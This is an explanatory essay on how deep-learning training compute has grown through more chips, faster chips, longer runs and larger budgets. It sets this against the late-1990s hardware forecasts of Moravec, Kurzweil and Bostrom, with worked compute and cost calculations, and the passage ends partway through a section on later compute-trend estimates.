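# Spending and hardware price-performance in the growth of deep-learning training compute

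## Training compute and the three ways it can grow

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations a machine performs each second. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models (the few largest at the time of their release) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, faster chips or longer training runs. Each route costs money in a different way, and much of the difficulty in explaining the growth is in separating the effects of hardware from the effects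 of spending.

### Why developers want more compute

Most current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training software repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. A language model is trained on tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict the next one.

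Developers want more compute because it has so far produced better models at a fairly predictable rate. *AI and Compute*, OpenAI's 2018 analysis, made this observation and tracked compute per model partly because the other inputs to progress, data and algorithmic ideas, are much harder to measure. Developers now rely on this predictability when they plan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the first open-weight model from the developer Reflection, models the relationship as prediction error = a × C^b + c, where C is training compute, b is a negative number and c is the error that remains no matter how much compute is used. Reflection found that its models matched the predictions across four orders of magnitude in compute. Under this formula, each halving of the error above c requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so a developer who wants steady improvement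 needs compute to grow exponentially.

Training compute is less closely linked to the abilities users care about than to prediction error. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on benchmark tests also rises predictably with training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) gives a more cautious account, describing the best attainable score as an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute, which flattens near the top. It also notes that data selection and later stages of training blur the relationship. Compute is probably best seen as an input that developers can measure and buy, and that usually improves a model's abilities.

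### Chips, clusters and training runs

Deep-learning models are trained mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many multiplications at once, but also on specialised equivalents such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A cluster is a large number of these chips connected so they can work on one model. A training run is the period during which the cluster trains that model.

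Beam is a convenient real case because Reflection published nearly all the relevant numbers. Pretraining, the main stage of training, used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million chip-hours. The chips sit in racks of 72, with very fast links inside each rack and slower ones between racks. Reflection used only 64 chips per rack for the run and kept the other eight as spares for when something broke. The run recovered from 103 interruptions.

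Four quantities determine how much compute such a run performs:

**compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × time**

The European Commission (2025) included this physical identity in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, as one way for developers to work out whether a model crosses the compute thresholds in EU rules. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs. Assuming the GPUs achieved 50% of their peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the training used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

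The fraction achieved, usually called utilisation, is well below one. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists the main causes: chips wait for data from memory and from other chips, and some work does not divide neatly among thousands of processors. Beam's utilisation averaged 18% of a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s while training was under way. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the finished model. Crashes, restarts and other uses of the cluster took the rest. Multiplying everything together gives about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

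This figure can be checked without any information about the hardware. For each token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training needs about six operations per parameter per token. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for any one token, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters used per token by the number of tokens and by six gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, within a tenth of the hardware-based figure. Agreement this close requires unusually full disclosure. In its 2018 estimates, OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three, and assumed a utilisation rate (usually 33%) where it could not count operations directly.

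The Commission counts all operations equally toward total training compute, whatever their numerical precision, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, describes the same practice. Chips run faster with less precise numbers, for example 16-bit instead of 32-bit ones, so part of an apparent increase in chip speed can come from switching to less precise ones.

Compute estimates also depend on what counts as part of a training run. They generally cover only the final run, which produces the released model, and exclude experiments and failed attempts. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for a model's whole development at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. The final run can itself include stages after pretraining, which an estimate based on pretraining alone would miss. Reflection, for example,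 spent about four weeks after pretraining on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards success. That stage used about 10,500 GPUs and more than twice the chip-hours of pretraining, although most of those chips were generating attempts rather than updating parameters.

Better chip utilisation could in principle be a fourth way to increase training compute. When Epoch AI broke down compute growth for frontier models, it had utilisation figures for only 22 of them and found at most a slight upward trend. Its main analysis therefore covers only the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run.

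### From operations to money

A second identity describes the same run from the point of view of whoever pays for it:

**compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar**

*EngGPT2* (2026) documents both the cost and the compute of a small training run. The run took about 250,000 GPU-hours, which cost €500,000 at an assumed €2 an hour, and used 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Each euro bought about 1.1 × 10^17 operations. A developer wanting ten times the compute could spend ten times as much at that rate, or wait until each euro buys more.

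The rate improves with price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys. This is different from chip speed. The Commission's examples use a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's A100 GPU and 989 trillion for the later H100, a gain of about 3.3 times. A buyer who also paid 3.3 times as much per chip would get no more speed for a given budget. Faster chips make computing cheaper only to the extent that their speed rises by more than their price, so measuring the improvement requires a record of prices as well as of which chips a developer used.

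The relevant price includes the servers and network that chips need, as well as the chips themselves. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a server costs about 1.64 times as much as the GPUs inside it, and that networking the servers into a cluster multiplies the cost by a further 1.23. A working cluster therefore costs roughly twice the list price of its GPUs, excluding the building and electricity.

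"Dollars spent" can mean two things, because the hardware outlives the training run. The acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the hardware used in the run. The amortised cost is only the part of the hardware's value that the run used up, usually with energy added. For OpenAI's GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate an acquisition cost of $800 million and an amortised hardware and energy cost of $40 million. They assume that chips lose value because better ones keep arriving, and that a chip is worth about 72% of its original price after a year. At that rate, a 90-day run on new hardware uses up about 8% of the purchase price.

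The choice of cost determines where the length of the run belongs. Suppose a developer keeps the same cluster and trains for five months instead of four. The purchase price does not change, so on the acquisition basis the extra compute came from time, which has to appear as a factor of its own:

**compute = acquisition cost × price-performance × utilisation × time**

When the cost is amortised, the longer run uses up a quarter more of the hardware's value, so the extra compute comes from a quarter more spending. The cost already includes time, so a separate term for time would count it twice. The same is true of renting, because a customer who pays by the chip-hour pays for every additional hour.

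Cottier and colleagues recommend amortised costs for studying the economics of training and deploying models over time, and acquisition costs for judging how much capital a developer must raise to enter the field. A longer run on a machine already owned may require little new spending, but it keeps the cluster from other work and uses up part of the time before it becomes obsolete. Run length matters under either measure because it cannot grow indefinitely. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are economically sub-optimal.

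Published figures for growth in investment do not always make clear whether they include the effect of longer training runs. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) divides a fivefold annual growth in compute by a 1.4-fold hardware improvement and attributes the remaining factor of 3.57 to growth in investment. The calculation has no term for training time, so any lengthening of runs is counted as investment. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compares the hardware cost of the leading machines with the cost of training on them, and cites longer runs as one reason the cost of training has risen faster.

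### Growth factors and log shares

An invented example shows how much the accounting matters. A developer trains a model on 1,000 new chips for 80 days. The chips cost $10,000 each, including their share of servers and networking. A year later, the developer trains a successor on 2,000 new chips for 100 days. These chips are 50% faster than the old ones and cost 20% more, at $12,000 each. Utilisation stays the same, and energy costs are small enough to ignore.

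A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. Here the factors are 2 for the number of chips, 1.5 for speed per chip and 1.25 for run length, so compute multiplies by 2 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 3.75 in a year.

Adding the components' percentage increases understates the total growth. The three increases are 100%, 50% and 25%, which add up to 175%, while compute rose by 275%. The other 100 points come from the factors multiplying one another and cannot be assigned to any one of them. Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. A component's log share is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the logarithm of the total growth factor. The shares can also be calculated in doublings. Growth of 3.75 times is about 1.91 doublings, of which the additional chips supplied exactly one, or 52%. Epoch AI uses essentially this method in its own breakdown.

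Price-performance rose by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, coincidentally the same as the growth in run length. The acquisition cost rose from $10 million to $24 million, a factor of 2.4. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, the amortised cost rose from about $0.7 million to $2.1 million, a factor of 3.

| Basis | Component | Growth factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | More chips | 2.00 | 52% |
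| | Faster chips | 1.50 | 31% |
| | Longer run | 1.25 | 17% |
| Acquisition cost | Higher spending | 2.40 | 66% |
| | Better price-performance | 1.25 | 17% |
| | Longer run | 1.25 | 17% |
| Amortised cost | Higher spending | 3.00 | 83% |
| | Better price-performance | 1.25 | 17% |

Cheaper computing accounts for 17% of the growth. Faster chips account for 31%, but the developer paid for 14 points of that through a higher price per chip. Cheaper computing has the same share on both cost bases, while spending's share rises from 66% to 83% when the longer run counts as money spent.

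The 17% log share is a share of the growth in the logarithm of compute, so it does not mean that cheaper computing alone would have delivered 17% of the final compute. If the example's rates continued for ten years, compute would grow about 550,000-fold. With a constant budget and constant run length, better price-performance alone would increase it about ninefold.

Training compute can grow through cheaper computing, larger budgets or longer training runs, and how much each has contributed is an empirical question. The answer bears on a claim that Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others made in the late 1990s, that the falling cost of calculation would by itself advance machine intelligence.

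## What Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom claimed in the late 1990s

The idea that falling computing costs would bring intelligent machines combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others. The price claim is that the cost of a calculation keeps falling exponentially. Someone could accept this and still expect a rich developer to build human-level machines early by spending more. The constant-budget claim is that falling costs are enough to bring human-level machines without unusual spending on any one of them. The feedback claim is that costs fall because cheaper computing attracts more money, which makes them fall faster.

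Between 1998 and 2001, roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, inventor Ray Kurzweil and philosopher Nick Bostrom published influential forecasts of when computers would match the speed of the brain. Each used roughly the same method, estimating how many operations a brain performs per second and extending the trend in computer speed until it reached that number. Their brain estimates describe the speed needed to run a machine that does a brain's work, not the total computation needed to train it.

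### Moravec's $1,000 brain

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10^14 instructions a second.

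Moravec checked his brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined moves at a rate equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with about one-thirtieth efficiency. This is weak support for the estimate, since nobody had measured that efficiency independently.

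In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange that accompanied the article, Anders Sandberg raised the more basic doubt that the retina, a highly specialised tissue, may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He instead counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex and reached 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that the end result of a computation matters more than the number of signals behind it. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, even a hundredfold error moves the forecast date by less than seven years.

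Moravec plotted how many MIPS $1,000 would buy from 1900 onwards. The computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. Computer performance doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. The essayist Gwern has called an earlier version of this price forecast "remarkably accurate".

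Engineers had warned in the mid-1970s, and again in 1996, that chips could not improve for much longer. Moravec replied that the first warnings had been wrong because the industry moved enormous resources into untried methods once it needed them. "Where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way," he wrote. So even his price claim depends on the chip industry's spending.

Moravec made the constant-budget claim about supercomputers. The most powerful experimental machines of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain. He expected their successors to more than match the brain's power a decade later. By his figures, supercomputers would be powerful enough around 2008, perhaps two decades before home computers.

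Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of people were available and the computer could run physical simulations that had no cheaper substitute. He thought a human-like machine would be worth building only once it cost less than the person it replaced, and he suggested a price of about $1,000 for the computer serving as its brain. Going from $20 million to $1,000 takes a 20,000-fold fall in price, or just over 14 halvings.

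### Training at the factory

The $1,000 threshold compares one machine with one worker. But earlier in the same article, Moravec noted that robots have an advantage over animals because a manufacturer can train a program once and copy it, whereas each animal must learn for itself. Developers of speech-recognition software already trained their programs for months or years and then sold each customer a finished copy. Moravec expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own processor, to work through large sets of training data. Manufacturers would then copy the results into large numbers of robots.

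Using a $20 million supercomputer to replace one worker is wasteful, but a manufacturer that uses it to train a million robots adds only $20 to the cost of each. The threshold therefore limits only what a buyer will pay for the computer that runs the program. The sensible budget for the computer that trains it depends on how many copies the manufacturer expects to sell.

Moravec did not draw this conclusion. He based his dates on the price of the robot's own computer and gave no date or budget for the factory machine. His constant-budget claim is therefore mainly about running human-level machines. It is much less clear what he would have predicted about spending on training, the kind of computing whose growth since the early 2010s we are trying to explain.

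### The big freeze

Many AI researchers of the 1990s thought human-level machines were centuries away, because half a century of work had barely produced machines with the abilities of an insect. Moravec answered that AI had "marked time" for thirty of those years. General computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to individual AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS. He called this "the big freeze" and blamed shrinking budgets.

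In the 1950s a few AI centres had the largest computers available, because governments and companies hoped for quick results in areas such as machine translation from Russian. The first programs were disappointing, but the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 sustained some American funding, though only enough for medium-sized machines. Military support fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and laboratories used ageing equipment through the 1970s. Funding improved somewhat in the early 1980s, but many more groups shared it. The table combines the machines in the article with prices from Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), a preview of a chapter in his book *Robot*.

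| Period | Typical computer for AI research | Approximate price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | DEC PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | DEC PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | DEC VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The numbers are rough. *Power and Presence* puts the most expensive early machines at $10 million. If one of them delivered a tenth of a MIPS, the price of a MIPS fell 100,000-fold by 1990, which matches the growth Moravec gave for computers in general. If it delivered nearly a whole MIPS, the fall was closer to 10,000-fold. In either case, smaller budgets per machine cancelled most or all of the benefit of cheaper computing. Total spending on AI computing may not have fallen nearly as much, because researchers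 moved from shared mainframes to their own computers, which greatly increased the number of machines.

In the published exchange, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether some AI researchers had much more powerful machines before 1990. Moravec conceded that a few did, but said the machines were of little use to them. In 1992 he tried to run a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 MIPS from his desktop workstation. He added that John McCarthy, a founder of the field, and others had taught generations of students that more computing power was unnecessary. But he still thought the main reason for the freeze was that AI research never had the money for a supercomputer.

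Computer chess was the most visible exception. Winning machines brought their makers so much free publicity that IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored chess programs, often by lending their best computers. Moravec also mentioned oil exploration and intelligence gathering, where high returns justified access to the largest machines. Deep Blue had 3 million MIPS in 1997, while ordinary AI programs ran on about 500 MIPS a year later. Money does not explain the whole difference, since most of Deep Blue's power came from 256 chips that could only analyse chess positions. Its general-purpose processors provided only about 1,000 MIPS.

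The freeze ended when budgets per machine fell to the price of a personal computer and there was no reason to spend less. The computing power available to AI programs then doubled yearly, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later caption for the same chart, continues the series to 1,000 MIPS in 2000. Moravec credited this growth with the advances of the 1990s in reading text, recognising speech and driving vehicles.

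The freeze supports Moravec's belief that computing power set the pace of AI. The price of computing fell steadily for thirty years, but AI programs gained almost nothing from it, so cheaper computing helps only if the budget for each machine holds up. The constant-budget claim depends on this condition, and Moravec's forecast assumes that budgets would hold up after 1990.

Moravec had not always assumed that budgets would stay constant. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in 1974 he had imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which could connect a million small processors in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he hoped for the kind of supercomputer that weapons laboratories bought. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, and he began to forecast when cheap machines would arrive instead. He had always thought that money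 could bring the date forward, and his account, though written thirty years later, suggests that the constant-budget claim began as a judgement about funders.

### What Moravec thought more money would buy

David Villa asked in the peer commentary why someone should not spend $20 million on a human-level machine, if only to prove it possible. Moravec thought that a serious attempt would cost hundreds of millions, and that too few people believed it would pay off. He compared AI with atomic physics before the Second World War, which had little support until the bomb made it important. He contrasted the exponential growth of computer power with the "merely linear increases bought by money". He said he would rather work patiently towards AI around 2020 than campaign for a crash programme that might save a few years.

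His exchange with Hanson includes a worked example of this. Suppose a researcher and a fully supported computer each cost $100,000 a year. The computer provides 100 MIPS in the first year, the cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. With 1,000 researchers and ordinary computers, the hardware is powerful enough in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and gives each a machine costing $10 million a year, the hardware is powerful enough in year 14. Spending a hundred times as much per machine saves six or seven years, because that is how long prices take to fall a hundredfold.

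Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in 14 years, however good their machines were. Hanson replied that the model left out how discoveries depend on the number of researchers. If extra workers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

The comparison between exponential and linear growth holds only for a single budget increase, where twice the money buys about twice the computing. A budget that doubles every year also grows exponentially. If prices halve each year as well, computing power quadruples annually, and the millionfold gap in Moravec's example closes in about ten years instead of twenty. None of his scenarios included a budget that kept growing, which is understandable because budgets per machine had shrunk for three decades.

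He did consider larger budgets. He wrote that Microsoft "or someone else" might decide to give its researchers much more computing power, which he thought would speed up the work somewhat, but not proportionally. He also hoped that a mass market for household and industrial robots would attract far more investment than any government programme. This resembles the half of the feedback claim that says useful products draw money into the field, but he did not account for it in his predicted dates.

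### Kurzweil's two models

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from 1900 to 1998. The doubling time fell from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and one year by the 1990s. Because growth had been so regular across mechanical, relay, vacuum-tube, transistor and integrated-circuit machines, he believed it would outlast any one technology.

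Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure if one calculation counts as one instruction. In 1997, $2,000 worth of specialised neural-network chips performed about 2 billion such calculations per second. If that speed doubled every year, it would roughly match the brain's by 2020, after 23 doublings. By the same reasoning, an ordinary $1,000 personal computer would do so in 2025.

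To explain the shrinking doubling time, Kurzweil suggested in the book that smaller transistors had always made circuits both faster and denser, but that chip designers had only recently learned to use the density to perform several calculations at once. This explanation did not involve spending, which became part of the theory two years later.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that as computing becomes more cost-effective, people deploy "greater resources" to develop it further, which increases the growth rate itself. He expressed this feedback in two models and set out their algebra more clearly in a later appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005).

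The first model leaves spending out. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Better knowledge gives better computers, and better computers help engineers gain knowledge faster:

**V = a × W**

**dW/dt = b × V**

Here a and b are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, so

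**W = W₀ × e^(abt)**

where W₀ is the starting level and t is time. V grows at the same rate. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time that never changes, and it reproduces the price claim. It cannot reproduce a doubling time that shrinks from three years to one.

In the second model Kurzweil added N, the total amount that people spend on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially at its own rate g from a starting level n:

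**N = n × e^(gt)**

**dW/dt = b × N × V**

Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing that the world buys. Since V still equals aW, the growth rate of knowledge at any moment is abN. When N doubles, the growth rate doubles and the doubling time halves. Solving the equation gives

**W = W₀ × exp[(abn/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)]**

which is a double exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. The solution in the 2001 essay contains a slip. It has only the square of time in the exponent, which gives accelerating growth but not a double exponential.

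In these equations, extra spending makes the price of computing fall faster, but cheaper computing has no effect on spending, because N is set independently of V. The feedback loop would be complete if N rose in proportion to V. Knowledge would then grow at a rate proportional to its own square and reach infinity in a finite time. Kurzweil notes in his appendix that an equation of this form has that result, but he rejects infinite knowledge as hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. *Models of Singularity* (2011), an extended abstract that classifies theories of runaway progress, places models by Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge in the group that generally reaches infinity in finite time.

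The model's fit to history is also weaker evidence for the role of spending than it appears. The growth rate of Kurzweil's fitted curve rises 3.4-fold over a century. In the second model the growth rate is proportional to N, spending on computation, so the fit implies that spending rose only 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000. But computing was barely an industry in 1900, and Kurzweil put the resources going into it at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, so actual spending must have grown far more than 3.4-fold. He could keep the mechanism by assuming that each additional dollar adds less knowledge than the one before, but neither version of the model has such a term. Evidence on prices and spending is needed to tell whether the loop operates at all.

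N is also total spending on computation, not spending per machine. It could grow a thousandfold because people buy a thousand times as many $1,000 computers, so the feedback claim is compatible with the constant-budget claim. By contrast, larger budgets for individual training runs increase the compute in those runs immediately, whatever their later effect on prices.

Although spending is part of his theory, Kurzweil dated his milestones by what small, fixed sums would buy. In the 2001 essay, he predicted that the computing power of one human brain would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. The power of all human brains together would cost $1,000 around 2049 and one cent around 2059. The 1999 book gives two prices for one brain's worth of computing in 2019. The price is $1,000 in the chapter summary for that year, but $4,000 in a passage from the book's timeline quoted in *Kurzweil's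 Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a critical blog post. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every year, this fourfold difference amounts to two years.

Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach the capacity of a brain around 2010, a decade before personal computers. He did not share Moravec's view that powerful machines would go to other uses until they became cheap, and he offered no economic argument against using supercomputers for AI. The $1,000 price seems to serve mainly as a standard measure for comparing one year with another. In the 2001 essay he called hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition", and proposed to get much of the software by scanning the brain in detail and copying its design.

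### Bostrom's supercomputers

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, based his dates on the world's fastest computers, whatever they cost. The fastest in December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second. For the brain, he used Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as a lower bound and 10^17, which would allow for simulating every neuron individually, as an upper bound. If their speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach 10^14 operations a second between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024.

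These dates are for the best machines anywhere, which he did not assume AI researchers could use. He expected leading AI laboratories to have the same capacity within ten years, "or sooner" if funding agencies appreciated the potential of human-level AI by then. His forecast therefore depends separately on the price of computing and on funders' willingness to pay for it.

Bostrom concluded that even massive funding would add little in the short term, because the US government had ordered a machine only twice as fast as the 1997 leader for $94 million. This is close to Moravec's point about linear increases, and the same reply applies to a budget that keeps growing. In a postscript from 2000, Bostrom wrote that the relevant measure was how much computing power a sum such as $100 million could buy, since designers were increasingly gaining speed by combining many processors. This measure still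 assumes a fixed budget, though one 100,000 times the size of Moravec's.

Bostrom was also more cautious about the price trend than the other two, and gave it little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. Chip research already cost $20 to $30 billion a year, and he warned that this funding would eventually level out and that progress could then slow. Like Moravec, he thought the fall in prices depended on continued spending by the industry.

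### Who held which claim

The three forecasts differ more in the budget they assume than in anything else.

| Author | Brain estimate, operations per second | Budget assumed | Expected date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | $1,000 | Before 2030 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | About 2020 |
| Bostrom | 10^14 to 10^17 | A leading supercomputer, around $100 million | 2004 to 2024 |

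The estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, while the budgets span a factor of 100,000, or nearly 17 doublings. A forecaster in 1998 therefore had more to gain from knowing who would pay for the machine than from a better estimate of the brain's computing power.

All three writers held the price claim, though Bostrom held it only for a limited period. Only Moravec argued for the constant-budget claim. The phrase "on its own" summarizes his forecast reasonably well if it means that no single machine would need an exceptional budget, but it goes too far as a summary of his whole view. He expected a large robot industry and many researchers to do the work, and his forecast depended on budgets per machine no longer falling.

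Kurzweil is the main source of the feedback claim, at least from 2001. The phrase "on its own" misdescribes his theory, in which growing spending produces the second exponential and software has to come from elsewhere. People still use the phrase mostly because, in his best-known predictions, he names a $1,000 computer and leaves out the spending behind it. The phrase fits Bostrom least well, because he based his hardware dates on machines that only governments and large companies could afford, and left it to funders to decide how soon AI researchers would get to use them.

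## Records of training runs: more chips, faster chips, longer runs

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom extended trends in what computers could do. Since 2018, researchers have estimated the training compute of individual models to find out whether AI developers actually used that capacity. Developers seldom publish a total, so researchers reconstruct most of these figures from whatever details a paper includes.

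### Estimating a single run

AlexNet, an image-recognition network that researchers at the University of Toronto trained in 2012, is the usual starting point, and it is small enough to work through by hand. OpenAI estimated its training compute in two ways. The first uses chip time. AlexNet's creators reported that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card had a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, and OpenAI assumed that the run achieved a third of it:

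**2 cards × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP**

The second method ignores the hardware and counts operations. AlexNet performs about 0.75 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, to process one image. Its creators ran 1.2 million images through it 90 times. Each pair counts as two operations, and a factor of three covers the extra work of adjusting the parameters:

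**0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP**

OpenAI's own figure for the second method is 4.7 × 10^17, presumably from less rounded inputs.

The two methods do not always agree this well. For a 2016 project in which Google's software designed and tested 12,800 small networks, OpenAI got 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP by counting operations and 2.8 × 10^21 from chip time. Google's translation system of the same year was harder to estimate. The final version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the run OpenAI had details for, but passed through it once instead of ten times, which implies 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI multiplied the compute of the smaller run by 32, roughly the geometric mean of that range.

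Epoch AI prefers to estimate compute by counting operations, because estimating it from chip time requires a guess about utilisation. When a model's developers disclose neither architecture nor hardware, it uses a third method, which fits curves relating benchmark scores to compute for models where both are known, then estimates the undisclosed model's compute from its scores. These estimates already assume a relationship between compute and performance, so they can't be used to study it, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such work.

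Epoch AI grades its training-compute estimates by how far off they might be. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times out of ten, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is graded speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the model's chips and training time. Its listed value is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% range of about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26.

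Errors this large would make a comparison of two similar models unreliable. If the errors are independent, they matter less for a growth rate measured over many models and many orders of magnitude. A bias that grows over time is more worrying. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%, but Reflection's Beam achieved 18%, so assuming the typical range would overstate Beam's compute by a factor of roughly two or three. Still, a twofold bias accumulating over ten years would change the annual growth factor by only about 7%.

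### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

In 2018 OpenAI applied these methods to well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. It found that training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google-owned DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, just over five years after AlexNet, so compute had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown more than tenfold a year.

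OpenAI attributed some of the growth to chips that performed more operations per second for a given price, but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Its description of the period makes this plausible. Most large results in 2012–2014 came from one to eight GPUs, each rated at 1–2 trillion FLOP/s. In 2014–2016 they came from 10 to 100 GPUs, each rated at 5–10 trillion FLOP/s. Between the geometric midpoints of these ranges, the number of chips rose about elevenfold and the speed of each chip fivefold, so the extra chips account for about 60% of the growth on a log scale.

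Software, as well as money, limited the use of more chips. Before about 2016, adding GPUs to a run brought diminishing returns because the software could not keep them all usefully busy, so a developer with an unlimited budget in 2013 could not have trained a 2017-sized model simply by buying the hardware. Researchers eased this limit by processing far more examples before each parameter update, and by turning to methods that divide naturally into separate jobs, such as testing many network designs at once or playing many games of Go.

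### Growth before 2012

OpenAI extended its record back to 1959 in a 2019 addendum and found that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012. This roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If training compute grew about as fast as hardware improved for half a century, budgets per training run probably did not change much overall.

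Doubling every two years from 1960 to 1990 multiplies training compute by about 33,000, while in Moravec's "big freeze" the machines available to AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS throughout those decades. The two findings are compatible because Moravec recorded the speed of the computer that a typical AI program ran on, while OpenAI recorded the total operations used to train selected learning systems. That total also rises when a computer of unchanged speed runs for longer.

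Early training runs were short, which left enormous room for longer ones. In Epoch AI's data, training the Mark I Perceptron of 1957, an early neural network, took about 7 × 10^5 operations. A machine performing a million operations a second would have finished in less than a second. A network that Bell Laboratories trained in 1989 took 1.5 × 10^12 operations, or 17 days on the same machine. Training compute could therefore have grown two-millionfold without any improvement in the computer. This is only an illustration, since one floating-point operation could take several of the instructions that Moravec counted, but it shows that a flat trend in machine speed is compatible with a rising trend in training compute.

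The samples differ too. Moravec described ordinary AI research, most of which did not involve training anything, while OpenAI chose headline results, some of which probably came from groups with unusually good machines. OpenAI saw little sign in its data of the "AI winters", the periods when funding collapsed. But the addendum added only about ten systems over five decades, each estimated to the nearest order of magnitude, so a slowdown of a few years could easily go unnoticed.

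### Why later estimates were lower

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues made the next large revision in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which used 123 systems where OpenAI's original analysis had used 15. They included systems that had more than 1,000 citations, had advanced the state of the art or were otherwise historically important. They estimated the doubling time of training compute at 21 months before 2010 and just under six months afterwards.

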